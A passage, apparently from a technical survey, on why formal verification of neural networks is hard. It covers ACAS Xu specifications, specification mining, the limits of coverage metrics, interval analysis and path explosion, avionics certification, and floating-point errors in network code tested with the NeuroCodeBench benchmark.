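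Katz and colleagues proved property 3 for all 42 networks on which they tested it. The proof covers every case that meets the formula's precondition, but the formula is much narrower than the English sentence. The precondition excludes an intruder 1,000 feet away. It also excludes one whose heading is just past exactly opposite, on the negative side, because the angles run from −π to π and the interval covers only the positive end. At the stated speeds, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart would meet in less than a second.

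Some counterexamples exposed problems in the specification rather than the networks. Under Property 2, "clear of conflict" must never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The property failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. Property 8 limits the advice to "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". The solver found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the plan was to retrain the network. In both cases, deciding whether the counterexample was a fault required knowledge from outside the formula.

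Katz and colleagues also tested the local robustness of one network at five arbitrary points. At three of them, the best advisory stayed the same for every change of up to 0.1 in the inputs. At the other two, it stayed the same only up to a limit between 0.025 and 0.05. They expect acceptable limits to differ from point to point, which is reasonable because the correct advisory has to change somewhere as an intruder comes nearer.

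A specification was possible here because there are only five inputs, each a physical quantity. An engineer can express "directly ahead" as an interval of angles, but not as an interval of brightness for a pixel in an image. The developers also had the lookup table as a reference, because the networks were built to compress it. Usually people train a network because they have no such reference. Even the table isn't a full specification, since it has entries only for selected situations, and Katz and colleagues report that the continuous networks can sometimes outperform it.

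### Learning the specification

When the inputs are pixels, researchers have tried to learn the missing precondition, an approach called specification mining. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives it from the network's activation patterns, which record whether each ReLU is on or off. In a well-trained network, inputs of the same class tend to produce similar patterns even if their pixel values are very different. A pattern can therefore serve as a precondition, and the verifier tries to prove that every input with that pattern gets the same label.

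Suppose we want to prove that N's output is positive. The pattern "h1 on, h2 on" holds wherever x1 is greater than the absolute value of x2, which is a quarter of the allowed inputs. There y = 2·x1, so the output is positive. But h1 being on is enough, because it then contributes a positive number and h2 never contributes a negative one. The coarser pattern "h1 on, h2 either" therefore guarantees a positive output for half of the allowed inputs. The basic algorithm of Geng and colleagues coarsens patterns in this way, one neuron at a time. It stops fixing a neuron's state, calls a verifier, and keeps the change if the proof still succeeds.

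They illustrate the gain on ACAS Xu, using the intruder positions for which the advice in a head-on encounter is "weak left". Robustness balls around three reference points cover 4.23% of this region. Separate patterns for the three points and their surroundings cover 7.64%, and a single pattern common to the three points covers 10.61%. A pattern learned from the whole region covers 26.36%, and coarsening raises this to 32.43%. That is almost eight times as much as the balls cover, but two thirds of the region remains uncovered, even though the network has only five inputs. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, they could estimate suitable patterns but not verify them.

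A pattern covering all the data of a class describes how one particular network reacts to an input, and the proof establishes which label that network will give. Geng and colleagues go too far in suggesting that such a pattern could count as a machine-checkable definition of the class. If the network has learned to treat foxes as cats, foxes may well share the pattern for cats, and the proof would still succeed. A definition that could expose this mistake has to come from outside the network being checked.

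In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues used human labels to help specify what they wanted to prove. They studied an Audi network that takes camera images and computes the next point and direction for a car to follow. They wanted to prove, for example, that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. "The road bends to the right" is part of the precondition, and nobody can write it as a constraint on pixels. So they used labelled images to train a small second network, the characterizer, to recognise right-hand bends from the values of neurons near the end of the main network.

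The verifier then searches for values of those neurons that make the characterizer output "yes" and the main network steer left. It can ignore all the earlier layers, which leaves a smaller network to analyze. But if the neurons could take any values, the search might find combinations that no real road produces. Searching over all possible pixel arrays has a similar flaw, because it produces counterexamples such as images without texture, which experts reject. Cheng and colleagues therefore assume that the neurons stay within limits observed on the training data, and they use a monitor to warn the car's engineers or systems whenever this assumption fails on the road.

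They used data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway to prove that the network does not suggest steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight there, and they suspect that the network itself is the reason. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the adjacent lanes, the characterizers did little better than chance, probably because neurons near the output no longer carry information that the output does not need.

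Their proof also assumes that the characterizer recognises every right-hand bend. If it misses some, the verifier leaves those images out, and the guarantee becomes statistical, depending on how often this happens. The characterizer is a smaller network with a simpler task, which is some progress, but it has no specification either.

### Starting from the whole system

None of the ten ACAS Xu properties requires the two aircraft to avoid colliding. Katz and colleagues leave it to future work to show that following the networks' advice avoids collisions. Some researchers would start with a requirement on the whole system, such as avoiding collisions, and derive from it what the network has to do.

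An automatic emergency brake must keep a moving car at least a minimum distance from any object. This requirement concerns physical distances and positions, so one can write it without describing a pedestrian in pixels. From it, one can work out when an error by the camera network matters. Missing a cyclist in the car's lane might bring the car too close, but mistaking a distant cow for a horse would not. Researchers have used this approach to narrow the search for harmful errors. Proving that there are none is harder, because the network would have to detect every object within braking distance, and stating that requirement again means defining an object in pixels.

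The approach has led to a complete proof in a case where the network receives measurements instead of images. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, consider a car driving in a crosswind on a straight road 6 metres wide. At each time step the wind changes by at most 1, and a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. The network takes the current reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change c(x, y) in the car's sideways velocity. The whole system must keep the car on the road, so the car's position must stay between −3 and 3.

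The requirement on the network follows with a little algebra. The car's last movement tells us its old velocity and the old wind combined, so its next position would be twice the current position minus the previous one, if nothing changed. Adding the controller's correction and the change in wind, and replacing positions by sensor readings, gives

next position = (c(x, y) + 2x − y) + wind change − 2·(current error) + (previous error)

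The last three terms can add up to at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. The car therefore stays on the road if the bracket stays strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. While the car is on the road, the readings cannot exceed 3.25 in either direction. So the network has to satisfy

for all x, y: |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25 ⇒ |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

Daggitt and colleagues proved the step from this formula to the whole-system requirement in Agda, a proof assistant that checks proofs people write with its help. Marabou, a network verifier, proved the formula itself for a network with more than 20,000 nodes. Daggitt and colleagues admit that the problem is easy and the network far too big for it. The one-line program c = y − 2x makes the bracket zero, so this task, like Pulina and Tacchella's robot arm, needs no learning. Still, the example shows where a network's specification can come from when its inputs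 are physical quantities and someone has modelled the surroundings.

### From a line of mathematics to a query

Once a property exists, someone still has to write it in a form that a verifier accepts. The usual format is VNN-LIB, which is used in VNN-COMP, the annual competition of network verifiers. Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) find it too weak and too verbose. Specifying local robustness around a single data point can take a couple of thousand lines when the input is an image, because VNN-LIB has no variable for a whole image and needs one for each pixel. An image of 28 by 28 pixels needs 784 variables. Each variable takes one line to declare, one for its lower bound and one for its upper bound, so the file reaches 2,352 lines before any line about the outputs. The format is manageable for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs.

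The VNN-LIB format also cannot express some properties without special tools. It can refer to only one network at a time, so it cannot state that two networks are equivalent, and it cannot refer to hidden neurons, so it cannot describe activation patterns. It also only lets users ask whether a solution exists. To check property 3, they have to write its negation, that "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any other advisory. The property holds if no solution exists. Mistakes in such a file are easy to make and hard to spot, particularly as VNN-LIB had no formally defined meaning.

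CAISAR and Vehicle let people write the property at a higher level and translate it for the verifier. CAISAR builds on WhyML, the Why3 tool's language, which Filliâtre used to write out Turing's proof. It can handle several networks at once and pass the same specification to many different verifiers. Vehicle, which was used for the car proof, works with fewer verifiers. Its types record the dimensions of each array, so it can reject a specification that applies a network to an image of the wrong size.

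Vehicle also addresses the mismatch between the quantities engineers reason about and the inputs a network receives, which a more concise notation alone would not solve. Engineers reason in metres or feet, but they usually rescale these values before passing them to the network. Other inputs, such as a yes-or-no switch, are not numbers and must be encoded. If the switch becomes 0 or 1, the simplest constraint for the verifier is that the value lies between 0 and 1, and the verifier may return a counterexample in which the switch is at 0.97. A later paper by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, also titled *Vehicle*, uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about physical quantities with proofs about the network's input vectors. Proof assistants can be used to reason about the car but cannot cope with large networks, and the verifiers that can handle those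 networks cannot represent the road.

In this later version of the car example, the readings range from −4 to 4 metres and the network receives them rescaled to between 0 and 1. A reading of x metres becomes x0 = (x + 4)/8, and the previous reading becomes x1 in the same way. The user writes the requirement in metres and states the rescaling. Vehicle then generates two queries for Marabou, one for each way of breaking the requirement. With the terms rearranged, one of them is:

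```
0.09375 <= x0 <= 0.90625
0.09375 <= x1 <= 0.90625
16*x0 - 8*x1 + y0 >= 5.25
```

Here y0 is the network's output. Rescaling the readings has changed the bound 3.25 to 0.90625, and has changed 1.25 to 5.25 by adding 4 to the right-hand side. If Marabou finds a solution, Vehicle converts it back into metres, so nobody has to interpret these lines directly. If Marabou finds no solution to either query, Vehicle passes the result to Agda with a fingerprint of the network file, so that the larger proof fails if someone later retrains the network. Daggitt and colleagues chose Marabou partly because the last line relates inputs to outputs, and tools that only compute which outputs a region of inputs can produce cannot handle such a condition.

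Vehicle can also turn the same specification into a loss function for training, though this training does not guarantee that the network will satisfy the specification. Daggitt and colleagues have proved in Agda that the translations for training and for verification agree with the original specification, assuming that networks compute with real numbers. They say that CAISAR does not close the embedding gap and that Vehicle closes it only for properties that Marabou can check, which have to be linear. They do not think Vehicle is easy to apply to computer vision or language, where there is usually no specification to translate.

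## Why do standard program-analysis techniques work poorly on networks?

Some networks, such as the ACAS Xu networks, have a written specification, but engineers still cannot treat them like ordinary software. Structural coverage, symbolic execution, abstract interpretation and deductive proof each rely on something that programs usually have and networks mostly lack.

### Coverage

Statement coverage is useful when different inputs run different code. A payroll program, for example, has one block for overtime and another for sick pay, and a test suite without any sick employees leaves the sick-pay block untested. A network performs the same multiplications, additions and ReLUs whatever the input, so a single input executes every statement. For this reason, Pei, Wang and colleagues, in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, consider statement coverage meaningless for networks.

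Branch coverage, which requires tests to take both outcomes of every condition, does little better. If a compiler turns each max in N into an if-statement, two tests are enough, because the input (1, 0) turns both ReLUs on and (−1, 0) turns both off. The code of a larger network is usually a loop that applies the same comparison to every neuron, so a single input will normally produce both outcomes.

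*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a substitute called neuron coverage:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test) / (all neurons)

With t at 0.75, ten randomly chosen inputs executed all the code of each of 15 networks but covered at most a third of the neurons. In three large image classifiers, they covered between 0.3% and 1.5%. Neuron coverage is based on the idea that each neuron detects some feature of the input, so a neuron that no test activates stands for an untested rule. Images of handwritten digits gave this idea some support. One image activated about 84 of a network's 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons, compared with about 46 for two images of different digits.

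On N, however, one test with x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0 turns on both ReLUs, which is complete neuron coverage at a threshold of zero. The test satisfies the postcondition y ≤ 1, but the postcondition fails at x1 = 1. Full statement coverage doesn't guarantee that a program is correct either, but neuron coverage also depends on details that don't affect what the network computes. With a threshold of 0.75, the same test covers neither neuron, since both output 0.5. Doubling the weights going into the two ReLUs and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's function unchanged, but both ReLUs then output 1 on this test and coverage rises from 0% to 100%.

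Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, examined whether test suites with higher neuron coverage find more defects. They modified two standard methods of generating adversarial examples to also increase neuron coverage, then used them to produce 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of defects found, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural. The study counted successful adversarial attacks as defects, so it provides little evidence about mistakes on ordinary inputs.

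Earlier reports had been more favourable. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that this was because the test generators were already searching for adversarial examples, and that this search probably found the faults regardless of coverage. Later comparisons fit this explanation. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues found that coverage-guided generation finds fewer defects than methods that follow the network's gradient towards an error. A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), confirmed this result.

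Researchers have responded with new criteria, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen. NLC, one of the leading criteria, measures how much the neurons in a layer vary, separately and together, over a set of tests. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that it lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. For example, if two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite contains every test in the smaller one. NLC avoids this by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. NLC also has no maximum, so engineers cannot use it to judge when they have tested enough.

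*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested coverage criteria on language models by comparing inputs that cause errors with inputs that merely contain random noise. The error-causing inputs added only 0.32% more coverage, which suggests that the criteria respond mainly to novelty. The criteria were better at measuring variety, since coverage reflected how widely the test inputs were spread in 26 of 33 configurations and how evenly they represented different categories in 30. A varied test suite is useful, but measuring variety is a weaker benefit than the one that made neuron coverage attractive.

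Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that researchers have also found a weak correlation between code coverage and faults in ordinary programs. But engineers can do more with a gap in code coverage than with a gap in neuron coverage. An engineer who learns that no test reached the sick-pay block knows which test to write and what the answer should be. If no test activated neuron 4,017, the engineer can search for an input that does, but has no reason to think that this input matters. Bensalem and colleagues trace the problem to the analogy between networks and programs. Neurons and layers lack the clear meaning that variables and statements have, so a measure that treats them alike may have nothing to do with the properties engineers want to test.

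### Aircraft certification

DO-178C, the standard for avionics software, relies on test coverage being informative. Engineers derive tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests reach. If the tests miss some code, either a test is missing or the code has no requirement behind it. For the most critical software, the standard requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means engineers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For a line such as "if the flaps are down and the speed is below 200", one pair of tests must show that the flap position affects the outcome, and another pair must show that the speed does.

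A ReLU has only one condition, so modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires only that its comparison come out both true and false during testing. One or two tests can achieve this for a network without revealing anything about it. Coverage also cannot reveal code that no requirement calls for, because the whole network is used to compute every output.

*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) includes a version of MC/DC for networks. One of its measures is sign-sign coverage, also described in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020). Tests must show that a change in the sign of one neuron can independently change the sign of a neuron in the next layer. An ACAS Xu network, with six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, has 12,500 such pairs, so this is a much more demanding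 test. But a programmer puts a condition into a decision to affect the outcome, whereas no one intended a particular neuron to influence another. Finding that it does or doesn't is therefore not evidence for or against the network.

Neural networks also have trouble meeting other parts of the standard. Urban and Miné point out that training is highly non-deterministic, whereas safety-critical development has to be predictable and traceable. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, contrast functions inferred from data with functions coded from requirements. An engineer can trace a line of flight software to the requirement it serves, but cannot do this for a single weight. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows engineers to rely on formal proof and emphasizes sound methods. If the network has a specification, a proof could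 replace some of the missing test evidence, but most network verifiers are sound only for real-number arithmetic.

Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up a joint committee on the problem in 2019. Its gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International), examines how and why engineers cannot reliably use the existing standards for AI. The committee's main standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, has taken longer. Slides from August 2025 gave a publication target of June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), while EUROCAE's *WG 114* page lists a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a second edition of its guidance in 2024 and proposed formal specifications for consultation in November 2025. In its guidance, EASA asks for "learning assurance",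 meaning evidence that the developers managed the data, training and testing properly. This evidence concerns how they made the network, so it stands in for line-by-line evidence but does not replace a proof of what the network does.

### The number of paths

For symbolic execution, each ReLU is a branch, so N has four paths, one for each activation pattern:

| h1 | h2 | Conditions on the input | Output y | Example (x1, x2) |
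|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | 2·x1 | (1, 0) |
| on | off | x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | (0, 1) |
| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | x1 − x2 | (0, −1) |
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | (−1, 0) |

The examples show that inputs can reach all four paths. On each path, N is a linear function, so the postcondition is easy to check. But each additional ReLU can double the number of paths. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

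A program with 300 if-statements in a row also allows 2³⁰⁰ paths, but an analysis tool can usually avoid checking them all. A typical if-statement tests one or two variables, and a solver can often quickly determine that two conditions exclude each other. The tool can also analyse a function once and reuse the result wherever the program calls it. In a fully connected network, however, every condition involves all the inputs, and no group of ReLUs does a separate job that the tool could analyse once and reuse.

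Far fewer patterns occur than the number of ReLUs allows. In a network with two inputs, each ReLU in the first layer switches along a straight line across the square of possible inputs. Two lines cut the square into at most four pieces, but three lines cut it into at most seven, so one of the eight patterns for three ReLUs must be impossible. In general, k flat boundaries in a space of d dimensions create at most

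C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d)

pieces, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of k. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network has k = 50 ReLUs and d = 5 inputs, which gives at most 2.4 million pieces, compared with 2⁵⁰ or about 10¹⁵ conceivable patterns. Within each piece the first layer is linear, so the ReLUs of the second layer again switch along flat boundaries and can cut the piece into at most 2.4 million smaller ones. Repeating this for six layers gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10³⁸.

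The true number is probably much lower. If all 300 ReLUs switched along single flat boundaries, the formula would give about 2 × 10¹⁰ patterns. This is only a rough guide, because boundaries in the later layers bend. Even with this very favourable count, a solver that needed a thousandth of a second for each pattern would take 230 days to check a single property of a network small enough to fit on old avionics hardware.

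The saving also depends on having few inputs. When the number of inputs, d, is at least as large as the number of ReLUs, k, the formula gives exactly 2ᵏ. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 inputs, so 300 ReLUs in the first layer could in principle show all 2³⁰⁰ patterns.

A narrow precondition helps more. In the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0), N has only one activation pattern, because both ReLUs are on throughout the ball. A ReLU is called unstable if the bounds a verifier computes do not determine whether it is on or off. With u unstable ReLUs, at most 2ᵘ patterns remain. This is one reason researchers can prove local robustness for networks that are far too large for proofs of global properties. As the ball grows, more ReLUs become unstable, and the number of possible patterns can again become too large to check.

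Serious verifiers don't list all the activation patterns. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' solver for ACAS Xu, starts with values that may violate some ReLU constraints and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it too many times. Urban and Miné note that in the worst case it would still work through every combination. It took several hours on the ACAS Xu properties, and over two days on one of them.

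Another option is to test the network instead of trying to prove something about it. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes concolic testing, which combines symbolic execution with runs on actual inputs. A tool can run one input and then use a solver to find another that changes a chosen neuron's output. This avoids the path explosion by exploring only some of the paths, so it produces tests rather than a proof.

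### What intervals lose

Abstract interpretation does not follow paths separately, so their number matters less. For N, with both inputs between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives:

```
x1 + x2  in [-2, 2]     h1  in [0, 2]
x1 - x2  in [-2, 2]     h2  in [0, 2]
y = h1 + h2             in [0, 4]
```

The true range of y is [0, 2]. The ranges of h1 and h2 are exact, so the whole error comes from the last addition. h1 reaches 2 only when x1 and x2 are both 1, while h2 reaches 2 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is −1, so no input makes both equal 2. But separate intervals for h1 and h2 don't record that the two neurons share their inputs. The analysis therefore has to allow for h1 = h2 = 2, and it cannot prove the true postcondition y ≤ 2.

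Interval arithmetic fails on x − x for the same reason. Pei and colleagues reduce the loss in their tool ReluVal, which keeps the formulas as long as it can and computes the numerical range only at the end. For N in the small ball around (0.5, 0), plain intervals give y in [0.6, 1.4], twice as wide as the true range of [0.8, 1.2], whereas the formulas add up to 2·x1 and give the exact range. Over the full range of inputs, however, each ReLU may be on or off, so no single linear formula describes h1 or h2, and the tool has to approximate, which brings back some of the loss.

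The error grows from layer to layer. Suppose we stack copies of N's hidden layer, each taking the two outputs of the previous one, and add biases large enough to keep every ReLU on. Each copy computes the sum and the difference of its two inputs. Interval arithmetic doubles the width of the ranges at every copy. But the sum of (x1 + x2) and (x1 − x2) is 2·x1, and their difference is 2·x2, so the true width doubles only every two copies. After ten layers the computed ranges are 32 times too wide, and after twenty, 1,024 times.

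Wider layers can make the overestimate worse. For a neuron with n inputs, the analysis adds n intervals, each multiplied by the size of its weight, as if all n inputs could take their most extreme values together. With 64 neurons per layer and weights of 1 and −1 in a suitable pattern, the ranges can be 64 times too wide after two layers and 4,096 times after four. These examples are deliberately bad, and real weights are less regular, but they show why depth and dense connections can make the ranges so much too wide. Ordinary programs have fewer such chains. A line of code typically combines a few variables, and tests such as "if i < 100" narrow the ranges again. A ReLU cuts off only negative values, so it cannot lower an upper bound that has become too high.

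When intervals are too coarse for a program, analysers use relational domains, which record how variables depend on one another. The polyhedral domain can record any linear inequality, and for N the fact h1 + h2 ≤ 2 would be enough. Urban and Miné say that polyhedra require much more computation than intervals, and in the worst case the amount grows exponentially with the number of variables. Domains that require less computation relate variables only in pairs. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about half a million pairs, and even exact knowledge of every pair might not be enough, because a neuron in the next layer adds up all 1,000 values.

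Program analysers limit the computation that relational domains require by applying them only to small groups of variables whose relationships are likely to matter, such as a loop counter and the array index that depends on it. They can choose these groups because the programmer used the variables together. In a dense layer, every neuron depends on the same inputs and feeds the same successors, so there is no small group to choose. Astrée, an analyser for C, also combines more than 40 domains, each suited to a particular aspect of the code. A specialist who investigates a false alarm can often recognise a programming idiom and add a domain for it. The equivalent for networks is a good approximation of the ReLU itself. For example, later tools use a linear relaxation that encloses each unstable ReLU between straight lines.

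### Proofs without lemmas

Turing could divide his factorial proof into parts because each variable had a specific role, and contracts let engineers divide proofs about larger programs in the same way. In avionics, for example, engineers use a prover to check individual C functions in place of some unit tests. Daggitt and colleagues say people usually treat neural networks as black boxes because the networks are large and nobody can decompose them into components with identifiable sub-tasks.

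We can always cut a network between two layers and write a contract for each half. The contract "h1 ≤ 2 and h2 ≤ 2" for N's hidden layer is true and easy to prove, but it only implies y ≤ 4. To prove y ≤ 2, we need the contract h1 + h2 ≤ 2. Since y is h1 + h2, this is the original postcondition, so the cut has saved no work. In a deeper network, a useful contract would have to relate many neurons, and the training data and code give no hint of what it should be. The exact set of values that a layer can produce would work as a contract, but describing it may be as hard as the original problem.

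Slicing, a standard way to make a program smaller before analysing it, also works poorly on networks because they lack separate parts. A slice for a variable keeps only the statements that can affect it. When an engineer verifies an aircraft's altitude display, for example, slicing removes most of the code for the cabin lights. In an ACAS Xu network, which has about 13,000 weights, a slice for one of the five output scores can omit the 200 weights that lead only to the other four, or 1.5% of the total. Property 3 compares all five scores, so its slice is the whole network.

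There are exceptions. In a convolutional layer, each neuron sees only a patch of the previous layer, though after several layers the patches usually combine to cover most of the image. An engineer can also remove weights that are zero, or ReLUs that are off for every input that satisfies the precondition. The proof about the Audi network left out all the layers before the chosen neurons, which shows that cutting a network can work if the engineer assumes limits on the values at the cut.

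In their proof about the car in a crosswind, Daggitt and colleagues use one contract for the whole network instead of dividing it, and they proved that contract separately with Marabou. They note that earlier work, which represented the network itself inside the proof assistant Coq, handled networks of only 10 or 20 nodes. Their approach treats the network as a single large lemma, which is still hard to prove.

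### Repair and retraining

When a proof about a program fails, the prover can usually identify the contract, assertion or loop invariant it could not establish, so the programmer has only a few lines to examine. A failed proof about a network may produce a counterexample, but the counterexample can't be traced to a particular weight.

Suppose we want N to satisfy y ≤ 1, and a verifier returns the counterexample (1, 0), where y is 2. Subtracting 0.5 inside each ReLU lowers the output there to 1. But at (1, 1) the first ReLU now gives 1.5 and the second gives 0, so the property still fails. Halving both output weights makes the property hold everywhere, but it also halves every other output, including those that were already right. Choosing between such changes requires knowing what the network should do on the other inputs, and, as before, we have no specification for those.

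According to Leofante and colleagues, Pulina and Tacchella considered in 2010 how to change a network's weights when verification fails. The natural repair is to add the counterexamples to the training data and train again. This may remove the fault without anyone finding its cause, which is an advantage over debugging by hand. But retraining can change every weight, and so can change the network's outputs for inputs unrelated to the fault.

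Retraining a network also invalidates earlier proofs about it, because retraining changes the whole network. In a conventional program, a programmer can rewrite one function and prove that it still meets its contract, and the proofs about the rest of the program remain valid. Bensalem and colleagues observe that developers of learned components work iteratively and aim for continuous improvement, so retraining happens often. Dolcetti and colleagues describe verification as a one-time effort unless the model changes, but developers who update a model every month would have to repeat it every month.

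Some proofs leave enough margin to hold after small changes to the weights. N satisfies y ≤ 2. If retraining changes each of the four weights into the hidden layer by at most 0.05, each ReLU's output changes by at most 0.1, because the inputs are no larger than 1. The output y then changes by at most 0.2, so the weaker postcondition y ≤ 2.2 still holds without a new proof. The postcondition y ≤ 2 has no such margin, and raising a single weight from 1 to 1.01 can break it. In a deep network, the effects of small changes accumulate as the interval errors do, so this kind of argument quickly becomes too weak.

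Dolcetti and colleagues recommend incremental verification, in which a verifier tries to reuse work from its proof about the previous network. For instance, if the verifier has found a good way to divide the inputs into cases, it can try the same division on the new network. It still has to recheck each case, and the method helps only if the two networks are similar.

### Could interpretability supply the missing parts?

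Networks may have parts with identifiable jobs that nobody has found yet. Interpretability researchers look for such parts by working out what individual neurons or groups of neurons compute. If they could show that one group detects the edge of the road and another estimates the road's curvature, engineers could write a contract for each group and divide the proof as they would for a program.

The explanation would not have to be trustworthy. Dolcetti and colleagues (2025) suggest having machine-learning models propose invariants for formal tools to check. A false proposal wastes time, but a sound checker will reject it, so it cannot lead to a false proof. Program verifiers already use guessed loop invariants this way. Dolcetti and colleagues also suggest that if a model can be split into independent sub-models, engineers could verify these in parallel. Both are proposals for research, and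 the second depends on the kind of structure that dense networks lack.

Some of the pieces exist. The activation patterns that Geng and colleagues learned act as preconditions expressed in the network's own terms, and the characterizer for right-hand bends links a condition on hidden neurons to a concept people can name. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses network verifiers to find circuits, small subnetworks that provably agree with the full network over a region of inputs. A proof about the circuit would then carry over to the network in that region, but first proving that the two agree involves the full network. The approach saves effort only if several later proofs can use the same circuit, or if agreement is easier to prove than the property itself. Other researchers have used explanations found by hand to shorten proofs about very small transformers.

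Standard program-analysis techniques depend on short, accurate descriptions of a program's parts. These descriptions usually exist for ordinary programs, because it is hard to write a function without knowing what it is for. Training rewards only the final answers, so a network may spread one job over thousands of neurons or use the same neuron for several jobs. It may also match a description only roughly, with small deviations everywhere. A description that is right 99% of the time can be a very good explanation, but a prover cannot use it as a lemma until someone has bounded the error in the other 1% of cases.

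## What happens when software verifiers are run on a network's code?

Network verifiers such as Reluplex and Marabou analyse a network as a mathematical function, but an aircraft or a phone runs it as a program that computes with rounded numbers. An engineer who wants a proof about the program itself can write the network as C code and give it to a software verifier, the kind of tool used to check device drivers. Researchers have now tested on a large scale how well these conventional tools handle networks.

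### Rounding and the order of additions

Most machine-learning libraries use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant decimal digits. After every operation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000095 apart, and between 16 and 32 the gap is twice as wide. Some neural-network hardware uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which have far wider gaps.

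Rounding makes the order of additions matter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because 16,777,217 can't be represented and rounds to 16,777,216. If the computer subtracts before it adds the 1, the answer is 1. A neuron with 1,000 inputs adds up 1,000 products, and the file that describes the network doesn't fix the order. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the order can change when parallel hardware splits up the sum, when libraries switch between algorithms for the same layer, or when software merges layers to save time. The same weights can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines.

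This is usually harmless, because trained networks tolerate small disturbances. But a proof must cover every allowed input, including those where a small disturbance would change the network's answer.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a small example. SoftSign is an activation function that engineers use as a cheap replacement for more expensive S-shaped ones:

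SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

In real arithmetic SoftSign never decreases as x grows. As a property of a program, this reads:

```
# precondition: x1 <= x2, both ordinary 32-bit numbers
a = x1 / (|x1| + 1)
b = x2 / (|x2| + 1)
# postcondition: a <= b
```

The postcondition fails for x1 = 15 and x2 = 15.00000286:

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 15 | 15.00000286 |
| Denominator, exact | 16 | 16.00000286 |
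| Denominator, 32-bit | 16 | 16.00000381 |
| SoftSign, exact | 0.9375 | 0.93750001 |
| SoftSign, 32-bit | 0.9375 | 0.93749994 |

The denominator has crossed 16, where the gap between adjacent 32-bit numbers doubles. Its exact value lies halfway between two of these numbers, and the tie-breaking rule rounds it up. As a result, the denominator grows by more than it should, and the quotient falls.

A verifier that uses real arithmetic would prove that SoftSign never decreases, which is true of the mathematical function but not of the program. The error is only about 0.00000006, but finding out whether such errors can add up to a wrong decision requires analysing the code of the whole network. Manino and colleagues note that errors in converting numbers have had serious consequences in conventional software, including the loss of a $370 million rocket.

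### 912 programs with known answers

Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs, to test software verifiers on such code. Each program contains a precondition, a piece of network code and a postcondition. The pieces range from single functions such as SoftSign to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The property holds in 450 programs ("safe") and fails in 462 ("unsafe").

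The researchers needed to know the right answers without relying on the tools under test. For functions of one number, they checked every possible 32-bit input, roughly four billion values. They built other networks so that the answer was known in advance. One group of these networks encodes logical formulas already known to have a solution or to have none. Each network's output can reach a certain value only if its formula has a solution.

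The remaining 331 programs come from VNN-COMP, the competition for network verifiers. To check the unsafe ones, the researchers ran the C code on counterexamples that network verifiers had found, and they dropped two of the original 208 programs because none of their counterexamples worked in C. For the 125 safe programs, they had to trust verdicts that network verifiers had reached with real arithmetic, so a few of these labels could be wrong.

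The researchers tested the 2024 versions of eight software verifiers, using the settings their developers had chosen for SV-COMP, the yearly competition for such tools. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program. All five researchers help develop one of the tools, ESBMC, but did not change it for the test.

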